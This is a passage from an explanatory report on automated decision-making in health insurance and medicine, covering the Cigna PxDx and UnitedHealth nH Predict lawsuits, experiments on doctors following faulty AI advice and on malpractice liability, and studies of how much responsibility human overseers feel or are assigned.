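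Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's report, since a system can pay most claims quickly and still deny the rest without a real review. The two accounts directly conflict on the doctors' role. Cigna says medical directors review claims when the codes don't match, while Muney told ProPublica that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Cigna also denies that PxDx is artificial intelligence, and in its answer to the lawsuit it denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). PxDx is much simpler than the tools that judges and child welfare staff use. But for a patient who wants to know if a doctor considered his case, it makes little difference whether the software uses machine learning or a list.

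The comparison with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is more relevant. Cigna says that Medicare also refuses claims that lack a suitable diagnosis code, without offering a conversation with a doctor. ProPublica had already reported that Medicare's automatic system stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. The same coding mismatch could support a refusal for wrong coding or one on medical grounds. By telling patients that their treatment was not medically necessary, Cigna presented its denials as medical decisions, which many states require a doctor to review.

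### What the California court decided

Six patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge, Dale Drozd, dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. At this stage a court mostly assumes that the allegations are true and considers whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), for example, repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds only as an allegation.

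| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Cigna owed them the benefits it refused | Dismissed for all six, who had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Cigna breached its duty to follow the terms of its plans | Survived for three, dismissed for three whose bills had not gone through PxDx |
| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Survived for two, dismissed for the same three and for one who sued too late |

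The second claim survived because, according to the patients, their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the patients themselves alleged that doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Drozd disagreed, holding that the plans' plain language does not allow an algorithm to make the decision even if a medical director "pushes the button".

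The patients can therefore pursue a complaint about how Cigna decided their claims, even though they have not shown that it owed them money. A patient whose treatment was unnecessary could still have been denied the review his plan promised. The remedy also differs from payment of a denied claim, because a court could order Cigna to change how it handles everyone's claims.

One part of the ruling rested on evidence. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that PxDx denials come with a separate letter and that three of the patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had received no such letter. The three patients offered nothing to contradict this, so Drozd found that PxDx had not processed their bills. The patient who sued too late had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, which undermined his argument that Cigna kept it secret.

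No court has found that Cigna acted illegally. By August 2026 only two of the six patients remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to file their arguments for representing a wider class of customers. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

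### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns pressure on staff who do look at individual patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the tool compares the patient with about six million others. Potter also describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

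The families' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the predictions. Such a target would turn a prediction into a recommendation to stop paying on a particular day.

The strictness of the 1% target depends on how managers applied it. If they applied it to each patient, an employee could depart from a 20-day prediction by only about five hours, which leaves no room for judgement about an individual patient. If they applied it to the average of 100 such patients, she would have 20 extra days to share among them. She could give ten patients two more days each, but could extend an eleventh patient's stay only if another patient left earlier than predicted. In either case, her job could depend on how often she disagreed with the predictions, whatever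 her reasons.

UnitedHealth denies liability and says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The court has not yet settled that question. Federal law displaced several of the families' claims, but the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived. As in the Cigna case, these claims depend on a promise in the insurer's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

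The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 200 of every 100,000 denials were appealed and 180 of those were reversed, the other 99,800 remain unexamined, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. Patients probably appeal when their case is strong, so the 90% figure is likely too high for denials in general.

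### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

In March 2026, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of internal documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers records of how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions and how much money the company expected to save. It also covers performance reviews and disciplinary records, back to November 2017, for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. UnitedHealth does not have to reveal the tool's source code or the data behind it.

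Those personnel records are probably better evidence than the code would be. The code could show how nH Predict arrived at 19 days for a patient, but not what happened to an employee who thought the patient needed 30. The order also covers policies from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so the families can look for changes in how the company treated staff. Elkins cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the families' account but doesn't show that the tool caused the increase.

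The case is still far from a verdict. UnitedHealth obtained more time to produce the documents, and the trial-ready date in the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) was 6 December 2027. On 1 September 2026 Elkins let the company add a new defence and asked both sides to propose new dates (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The defence is the "filed-rate doctrine", which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth wants to use it against the families' argument that customers overpaid for their insurance because their premiums paid for a review process that nH Predict replaced (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

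### Software may pay, but a clinician must refuse

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers can still let software pay claims. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as artificial intelligence, so it would matter little whether PxDx counts as an algorithm.

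Before SB 1120, California already allowed only a qualified clinician to deny or modify a request for care on medical grounds. The patients suing Cigna rely on that older rule. SB 1120 adds detail about what the clinician must consider.

Federal rules vary with the type of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare that covered Lokken, a doctor or other suitable professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The Medicare agency said in guidance in February 2024 that software may help predict a patient's length of stay, but that insurers cannot end coverage on the prediction alone. For most employers' plans, federal rules require the insurer to consult a health professional when a patient appeals against a medical judgement, but not when it first refuses the claim. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that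 rate, the requirement would not apply to 285,000 of 300,000 denials.

It makes sense to require a clinician's judgement before refusing a claim but not before paying one, because patients are less able than insurers to find and correct mistakes. An insurer that pays for an unnecessary test loses its own money or its client's, so it has a strong incentive to look for the error. A patient who gets a wrongful denial may not know that it is wrong, or may decide that $350 is not worth months of letters.

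This protection would raise premiums somewhat, because insurers would pay for more tests that patients did not need. If a proper review costs $300 and the test costs $350, the insurer saves at most $50 by reviewing and refusing the claim. It would do better to pay without a review unless it expects at least 86% of reviews to end in a refusal. Drozd acknowledged this trade-off when he wrote that Californians can no longer accept decisions by something other than a clinician in exchange for a lower premium.

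### Why a signature may show little

When a rule requires a clinician to decide a claim, the clinician can easily end up only signing it. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. The company also put time pressure on doctors who reviewed requests individually, according to Debby Day, a former medical director. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Day's managers told her to work faster or risk dismissal. She had been finding mistakes in files prepared by nurses, including one that listed a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation under the mother's name. Correcting that mistake avoided an almost certain denial, but a count of completed cases would not reflect that.

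A signature can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter appeared to have judged his case, but the decision came from the people who wrote the list and those who chose to have denials signed in batches. She is still responsible for signing something she had not read. But disciplining her would not change the list or the batch signing, and the next medical director would receive the same scorecard.

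Regulators could ask insurers for better evidence than a doctor's signature. Insurers could record whether the doctor opened the file, but a doctor under pressure can open a file without reading it. Having outside doctors review a random sample of denials, including those not appealed, would be more reliable. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points, whether the insurer had issued 3,000 denials or 300,000. The review would also show whether denials that took a second were wrong more often than those that took ten minutes, which neither lawsuit has yet established.

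## Doctors who accept or reject AI advice: errors and legal liability

Doctors making a diagnosis usually examine the evidence themselves, unlike insurers' medical reviewers, who may sign a denial without opening the file. Doctors can therefore check an AI's advice against the evidence, but experiments suggest that they often accept bad advice anyway. Experiments also suggest that jurors may blame doctors more for rejecting good advice than for accepting bad advice.

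### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of the malfunction.

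Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI's advice was wrong in every case in the last block, so participants accepted wrong advice 42% of the time. They would have been more accurate in the first block if they had accepted every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they would have been more accurate without the AI, judging by the answers that half of them gave before seeing its advice.

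Only six of the 48 reported the decline unprompted, and only 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of recordings correctly by herself, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and eight of the last ten. That is a big change, but she can't tell from the disagreement alone whether she or the AI is wrong.

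Participants seem to have doubted themselves as the AI got worse. Those who answered before seeing the advice became less confident in their first answers, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. A hospital that logged many doctors' first answers could spot their growing disagreement with the AI more easily than any one doctor could. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers should help to monitor these systems.

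Making participants answer before seeing the advice, as the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests, didn't help here. In the last block, those who answered first ended up with 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. The gap could be chance (the 95% range is roughly −2 to 27 points), so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm. But the answer-first group's initial answers were more accurate than its final ones, so some participants must have replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

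Schlicker and colleagues point out that participants worked in a quiet laboratory on a single task, with no patient to examine and no other information such as vital signs. The AI's reliability only declined, and did so quickly, whereas a real fault might be subtle or intermittent. They also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched images. The images probably mattered less, because participants' first answers remained accurate despite the same mismatch.

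Experience made no difference in this study, but only 11 participants were experienced doctors. It did matter in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found that very experienced radiologists resisted false alarms, while inexperienced ones ordered more follow-up examinations because of them.

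### Combinations of advice and response

Jurors see only the decisions that end in harm. Suppose a cancer drug has a standard and a non-standard dose. One is right for the patient and the other will harm her. The AI recommends one, and a doctor who rejects that dose gives the other, so rejecting the recommendation also means overriding it.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested a case like this in an experiment. An AI recommends a dose of either 900 mg or an unorthodox 4,500 mg for a woman with ovarian cancer, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the decision was "one that could have been made by a reasonable physician". A higher rating implies less risk of liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical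 Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average ratings from US adults in both papers, starting with the 2021 paper.

| AI's advice | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and right | Standard care, no harm | Non-standard care, harm (3.87; later 4.74) |
| Standard and wrong | Standard care, harm (5.77; later 5.45) | Non-standard care, no harm |
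| Non-standard and right | Non-standard care, no harm | Standard care, harm (4.55; later 5.03) |
| Non-standard and wrong | Non-standard care, harm (5.09; later 5.16) | Standard care, no harm |

The doctor who gave the standard dose on the AI's advice got the best rating, and the one who gave the non-standard dose against its advice got the worst. In both cases the patient came to harm.

In the 2021 results, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. The AI's recommendation therefore raised the score by about 1.2 points for either dose, while choosing the standard dose raised it by only about 0.7. A doctor who rejects unorthodox advice and keeps to normal practice may be less protected from liability than she expects.

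Tobia and colleagues analysed 1,356 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey and excluded most of the others for failing comprehension checks. This left groups of 284 to 401 people, so the checks probably removed more people from some versions than from others. But the results held when the researchers included everyone.

The later study, of 1,202 US adults, found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. When the AI gave standard advice, the gap between accepting and rejecting it was 0.7 points, down from 1.9 in the earlier study. The AI's backing made a difference of about 0.4 points with either dose. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the change in wording may have mattered, since the new version told participants to imagine that they were jurors in a lawsuit. The results don't show which explanation is right.

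Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed Germans, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The 248 German doctors rated accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31, about the same gap as among US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that these doctors, like the lay participants, weighed both the AI's advice and standard care. But whether the care was standard had no statistically significant effect on the doctors' ratings, so the results are equally consistent with their considering only the AI's advice. The 1,358 German laypeople gave more weight to standard care. If the doctors are typical of court experts, replacing jurors with experts would not remove the penalty for rejecting an AI's advice. However, the doctors came from four academic hospitals and may have had little experience of giving evidence in court.

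### A radiologist who misses what the AI found

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues had more than 1,300 people act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case the radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in another a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

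In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, and 50% did when an AI had also found nothing. According to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), the share rose to 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed, and 78.7% sided with the patient in the other case, a missed lung cancer, when the AI had flagged the cancer. In the brain bleed case, the AI's flag therefore raised support for the patient by about 17 percentage points, while its agreement with the radiologist lowered support by only about six. The six-point drop could easily be chance if about 260 people read each version.

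Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes helped the radiologist. Some of those who read that the AI had also found no bleed were told its false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. A third of those told the rate sided with the patient, compared with half of those who were not. Presumably the radiologist's mistake looked more excusable once people knew that an AI could make it too. Bettelheim reports that giving jurors error rates also reduced the share who ruled against the doctor.

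When the AI has flagged something, the more useful figure is the share of its flags that are false. In the aneurysm study's example, 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and the AI detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and about 162 without one. Nine out of ten flags would be false, so a radiologist who reads carefully should dismiss most of them. A juror who knows only that the AI was right about the patient in the lawsuit wouldn't know how often its flags are false.

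The research team then varied how the radiologist worked in an experiment published in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about the missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants who read the first version thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the second. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

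Both radiologists made the same mistake, so the extra reading protected the doctor legally but didn't help the patient. A second look might catch some errors, but the heart-sound study gives reason to doubt that judging a case both before and after seeing the AI's advice improves accuracy. A hospital that adopts this routine could therefore reduce its legal risk and still have as many misdiagnoses, so it should measure errors separately.

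### Following advice one doubts

These results could push a doctor to follow advice she thinks is wrong. Suppose she believes that the AI's recommended treatment has a 20% chance of harming the patient and that her own choice has a 15% chance. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, and wins 40% of the time if she accepted the advice and 60% of the time if she rejected it. Her risk of losing a lawsuit is then 8% if she accepts the advice and 9% if she rejects it, so she is legally safer with the treatment she considers worse.

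With these odds, rejecting the advice is legally safer only if it reduces the risk of harm by more than a third. If her own choice had only a 5% chance of harming the patient, her risk of losing a lawsuit would fall to 3%. Tobia and colleagues argue more generally that jurors' attitudes affect who pays after harm occurs, but that a doctor who is confident the advice is dangerous still protects herself best by preventing the harm. The pressure to accept the advice is therefore greatest in close cases, where she has only a modest reason to prefer her own judgement.

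The risk of a lawsuit gives radiologists another reason to follow up an AI flag. If they order another scan and it shows nothing, the patient has lost time and may have worried, but has little reason to sue. If they dismiss a correct flag, the patient can use the AI's output as evidence against them. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because the consequences of disagreeing are too serious. In the aneurysm example, following up every flag would mean nine unnecessary examinations for each aneurysm found. Judges setting bail face a similar imbalance, because only their lenient mistakes become visible.

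None of these experiments measured what doctors do when they fear a lawsuit. They show that an incentive probably exists, but its strength depends on how often patients sue, what insurance covers and whether doctors know how jurors think. Tacconelli and colleagues expect liability to influence doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

### What malpractice law asks

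Participants in these studies gave an opinion after reading a short description, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides, deliberates and applies the judge's instructions. Most claims settle before reaching a jury, but the likely verdict still affects how much each side will accept.

US law traditionally judges doctors by what other doctors normally do, though some states now judge them by what a reasonable doctor would do. Under either test, having provided standard care is a strong defence. According to one legal analysis, reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the "safest" use of medical AI is to confirm decisions that doctors would make anyway. On that view, a doctor should be wary of accepting non-standard advice. Mock jurors, however, rated accepting such advice at least as highly as rejecting it.

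Most legal experts hold the doctor responsible for a decision that an AI only assists, according to the 2026 review *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. But if using an accurate tool becomes standard care, ignoring it may become negligent, which could also move the law towards the jurors' view.

English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under this test a doctor is not negligent merely because she rejected advice from a system that is more accurate on average. She should have to justify her decision if a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidelines, has endorsed the tool for cases like hers and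 she can understand why it gave that advice. She could also be negligent for following the advice if she used the tool on a kind of patient for whom nobody had validated it, or ignored test results that contradicted the advice.

This makes a recorded reason valuable. A note that the flagged spot is a normal blood vessel, unchanged since an earlier scan, gives an expert something to assess. A missing record may count against the defence. Berz cites a case in which an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence. She thinks courts could treat a hospital similarly if it failed in a duty to record an AI's output or how the doctor weighed it. But a note also proves that the doctor saw the flag, so a careless reason could weaken the doctor's defence. The mock-juror experiments did not test recorded reasons, so it is unclear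 how much they would sway a jury.

Berz wants doctors to record how they reached their decision both when they accept AI advice and when they reject it, but busy doctors might paste the same sentence into every file.

Experts told Bettelheim in November 2026 that few precedents show how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. An earlier wrongful death case in Alabama involved software that screened for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A doctor's power to reject a recommendation can therefore protect the company that produced it, even if she has little means of checking it. The ruling on the developer doesn't settle when a doctor is negligent for accepting or rejecting the software's advice.

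The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, wants to change this division of responsibility. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product harms a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a related brief in which the association assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations.

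The effect of such a law would depend on what counts as using a product "as intended". If the law protected doctors who accepted wrong advice but not those who rejected right advice after careful thought, it would widen the gap that the mock jurors created. If it protected any reasoned response to the advice, provided doctors recorded their reasons, they would be freer to act on their own judgement.

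## Felt and assigned responsibility: a drone oversight experiment

A doctor who distrusts an AI's advice can usually choose another treatment. Some systems, however, block every action that fails a safety check, which may leave the reviewer only one option. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this restriction affects people's sense of responsibility when something goes wrong. People with a single option felt much less responsible for a crash than people with two or more. Others might still blame them, and experiments on how observers assign responsibility have produced conflicting results.

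### Ten flights and an unavoidable crash

The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone that showed readings such as battery level, wind speed and distance to the next obstacle. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as strong wind or a broken propeller. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six buttons appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular spot. Participants had seven seconds to press one or reject all six options.

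A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the buttons active, depending on the participant's group, and greyed out the rest. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that only one action would save the drone in each of the first nine flights, and that the AI never greyed it out. In those flights, participants with one active button therefore saved the drone whenever they pressed it. In the tenth flight no action worked, so that everyone would have a crash to judge.

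Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. They rated the same statement about the system and about its developer. They also said whether they had caused the crash, whether they could have prevented or foreseen it, and whether they understood why it happened.

### How responsible participants felt

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The effect was large, with the number of options accounting for about 36% of the variation in how participants' answers ranked. But the groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from each other.

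Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI did not change either, but the results section includes a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. The effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation. Participants therefore don't seem to have shifted most of the responsibility they stopped feeling to the AI or its developer. They may have assigned it to someone the questionnaire left out, such as the company operating the drone.

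The groups also differed in their experience before the crash. Figures in the 2024 paper imply that in the first flight only about half of the participants with two options chose correctly, and about a third of those with six. People who have crashed drones through their own mistakes may assume that the next crash is their fault too, while someone who has saved nine drones by pressing the only available button has good reason to blame the system for losing the tenth. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of having no choice. Participants also had little experience of flying drones, and nobody suffered from the crash.

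### Knowledge and causal influence

Faas and colleagues use two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility. The person must understand the situation well enough (the epistemic condition), and her actions must cause or contribute to the outcome (the causal condition). Suppose a drone lands on a crowd. The overseer meets both conditions if she saw the crowd and pressed "land". She meets only the causal condition if she pressed "land" when a faulty camera showed her an empty field, and only the epistemic condition if she saw the crowd but her controls did not work.

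Participants with one option rated both their knowledge and their causal role lower than those with more options did. The number of options explains about 21% of the variation in causal role ratings but only 7% in knowledge ratings, so participants with one option mainly felt they had less influence.

Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, so participants with six options had no more influence over the outcome than participants with one. Those with six presumably believed that another button would have worked, so their sense of responsibility depended on how much choice they appeared to have. A designer could therefore make reviewers feel responsible by adding useless alternatives. Faas and colleagues call these "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not count as human oversight.

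### Approving the only option

Participants with one option could approve or reject it, but could not override it with another action. Rejecting it left the drone in trouble, a fallback at least as unattractive as a closed school in Oregon. They rejected the option in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

A person who presses the only button is still one of the causes of what follows, but her judgement hardly affects the outcome. Suppose she thinks the recommended landing has a 30% chance of saving the drone. If rejecting it means a certain crash, she should approve it, as she should at 5% or 95%. Now suppose that after a rejection the drone hovers until an experienced pilot takes over, and that the pilot saves it 60% of the time. She should then approve the landing only if she thinks its chance of success is above 60%, so her approval shows that she judged it the better choice. A single recommendation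 can therefore leave the reviewer a real decision, provided the fallback is tolerable. The experiment didn't test a fallback like this.

Participants with one option made the most accurate decisions because the AI was right in the first nine flights. In those flights, they could only lower accuracy, by rejecting the right action or missing the deadline. When the AI failed in the tenth flight, they could not correct it. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required if the design removes the overseer's responsibility and gains little from their involvement.

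The loss of choice also made the work feel less worthwhile. After the first flight, participants with one option rated the work's meaningfulness about 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale than those with six. After the tenth, the gap was nearly 0.9 points. The session took about 40 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people who do this work for months stop paying attention.

### How others judge people who follow advice

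In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied observers who could punish real people. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged each combination of advice and choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three points from the decision-maker.

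| Decision-maker's choice | Complied with advice | No advice | Defied advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4.3 points | 5.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Generous | 1.7 points | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |

Following advice reduced the punishment for selfishness by about a fifth. Defying advice increased punishment even for people who ignored a selfish suggestion and gave money away, though only slightly. A reviewer who overrides bad advice may therefore get less credit than she deserves.

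Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference to punishment. The observers also divided responsibility between decision-maker and adviser on a 100-point scale. They assigned 84 points to selfish decision-makers who had defied a person's advice, 62 to those who had followed a person's advice, and 64 to those who had followed an AI's. They therefore assigned slightly less responsibility to the AI than to a human adviser. Leib and colleagues call these responsibility results exploratory.

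Some people also seem to feel less responsible after following a computer's advice. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine buying the wrong phone on the advice of a website or a shop assistant. Participants rated their responsibility at 6.6 out of 10 after the website's advice and 8.4 after the assistant's. But the researchers kept only 38 of 85 participants, and the difference was statistically significant only when they asked the same questions about a later scenario.

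### Teams and delegation

Working alongside an AI can increase the share of responsibility a person is assigned. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a colleague. An audit then attributed an error, such as discriminating against applicants, to the team without identifying which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

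| Study | Participants | Who judged the employee | Share with a human teammate | Share with an AI teammate | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant as the employee | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Observer | 51 | 66 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | As above | Observer | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Participant as the employee | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
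| 4 | 601 in both versions | Observer | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |
| 4 | As above | Participant as the employee | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, and values around 0.5 count as medium. Nyilasy and colleagues think people assign more responsibility to the human because they see her as freer to decide than the AI. In the second study, perceived freedom statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the employee's share. The researchers measured perceived freedom but didn't vary it, so this explanation needs a further test. They also didn't register their plans in advance, and every scenario was about bank loans.

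Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found something closer to an escape from blame. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a third person's bonus. The delegate was another participant for one group and an algorithm with a matching error rate for the other. The third person decided in advance how much to raise or cut the chooser's pay for success and for failure, up to 40 units worth ten cents each.

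People who had delegated to a machine that failed received an average of 13.0 units, compared with 8.5 for people who had failed through their own work (p = 0.041). With human delegates, the averages were 8.3 and 7.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. "Escaping punishment" therefore meant getting a reward that was 44 cents larger on average.

Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine protects people better than delegating to another person, but they report no direct test of this. The benefit of delegating was about 3.5 units larger with a machine. Their p-values imply a 95% range of roughly −2 to 9 units for that difference, so there may be no difference at all. Participants delegated to the machine more often than to a person (56% versus 46%), but this gap was not statistically significant.

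### Why the findings seem to conflict

These studies made different comparisons, so most of their results can be true together. A loan officer might take 50 points of responsibility when she works with a colleague, 65 with an AI, and 40 with an AI that leaves her one option. The rise from 50 to 65 fits Nyilasy and colleagues' results, and the drop to 40 fits Faas and colleagues'.

| Experiment | Who judged | What the person did | Compared with | Result for the person |
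|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | The person herself | Pressed the only button an AI left active | Having two or more buttons | Felt much less responsible |
| Beretta and colleagues | The person herself, in an imagined case | Followed a computer's bad advice | Following a shop assistant's | Felt less responsible |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | The person herself or an observer, in an imagined case | Worked in a team with an AI | Working with a colleague | 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 |
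| Leib and colleagues | An observer | Followed selfish advice | Acting selfishly without advice | About a fifth less punishment |
| Feier and colleagues | The person affected | Delegated to a machine that failed | Failing by her own work | 4.4 units more pay |

In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, working with an AI raised the employee's share of responsibility by a similar amount whether participants imagined being the employee or judged another employee. Participants did assign the employee 8 to 10 points less responsibility when they imagined being that employee.

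The person's role probably matters more. Someone who follows advice can point to an outside influence, and someone who delegates has handed over the task. But a team member is still doing the work when the error occurs, so she looks like the one who should have caught it. The advice experiments are consistent with the mock jurors' leniency towards doctors who accepted an AI's advice, and with the possibility that the legislature's recommendation protected Kentucky's judges.

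How researchers ask about responsibility can also create a difference. Nyilasy and colleagues' slider let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the machine. A participant who thought that machines can't be responsible, or that the bank was at fault, could only assign more to the employee or leave the slider near the middle. Faas and colleagues used separate scales, so participants could reduce their own responsibility without increasing anyone else's. The choice of comparison also matters in driving research. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

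Finally, people don't always punish someone more when they hold them more responsible. Leib and colleagues' observers considered people slightly more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but didn't pay to punish them more. Feier and colleagues measured only payments. They described the result as shifting "blame" in their 2021 preprint, but as avoiding "punishment" in the published version (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), which is closer to what they measured.

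### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator for an automated system's failure even though the operator had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

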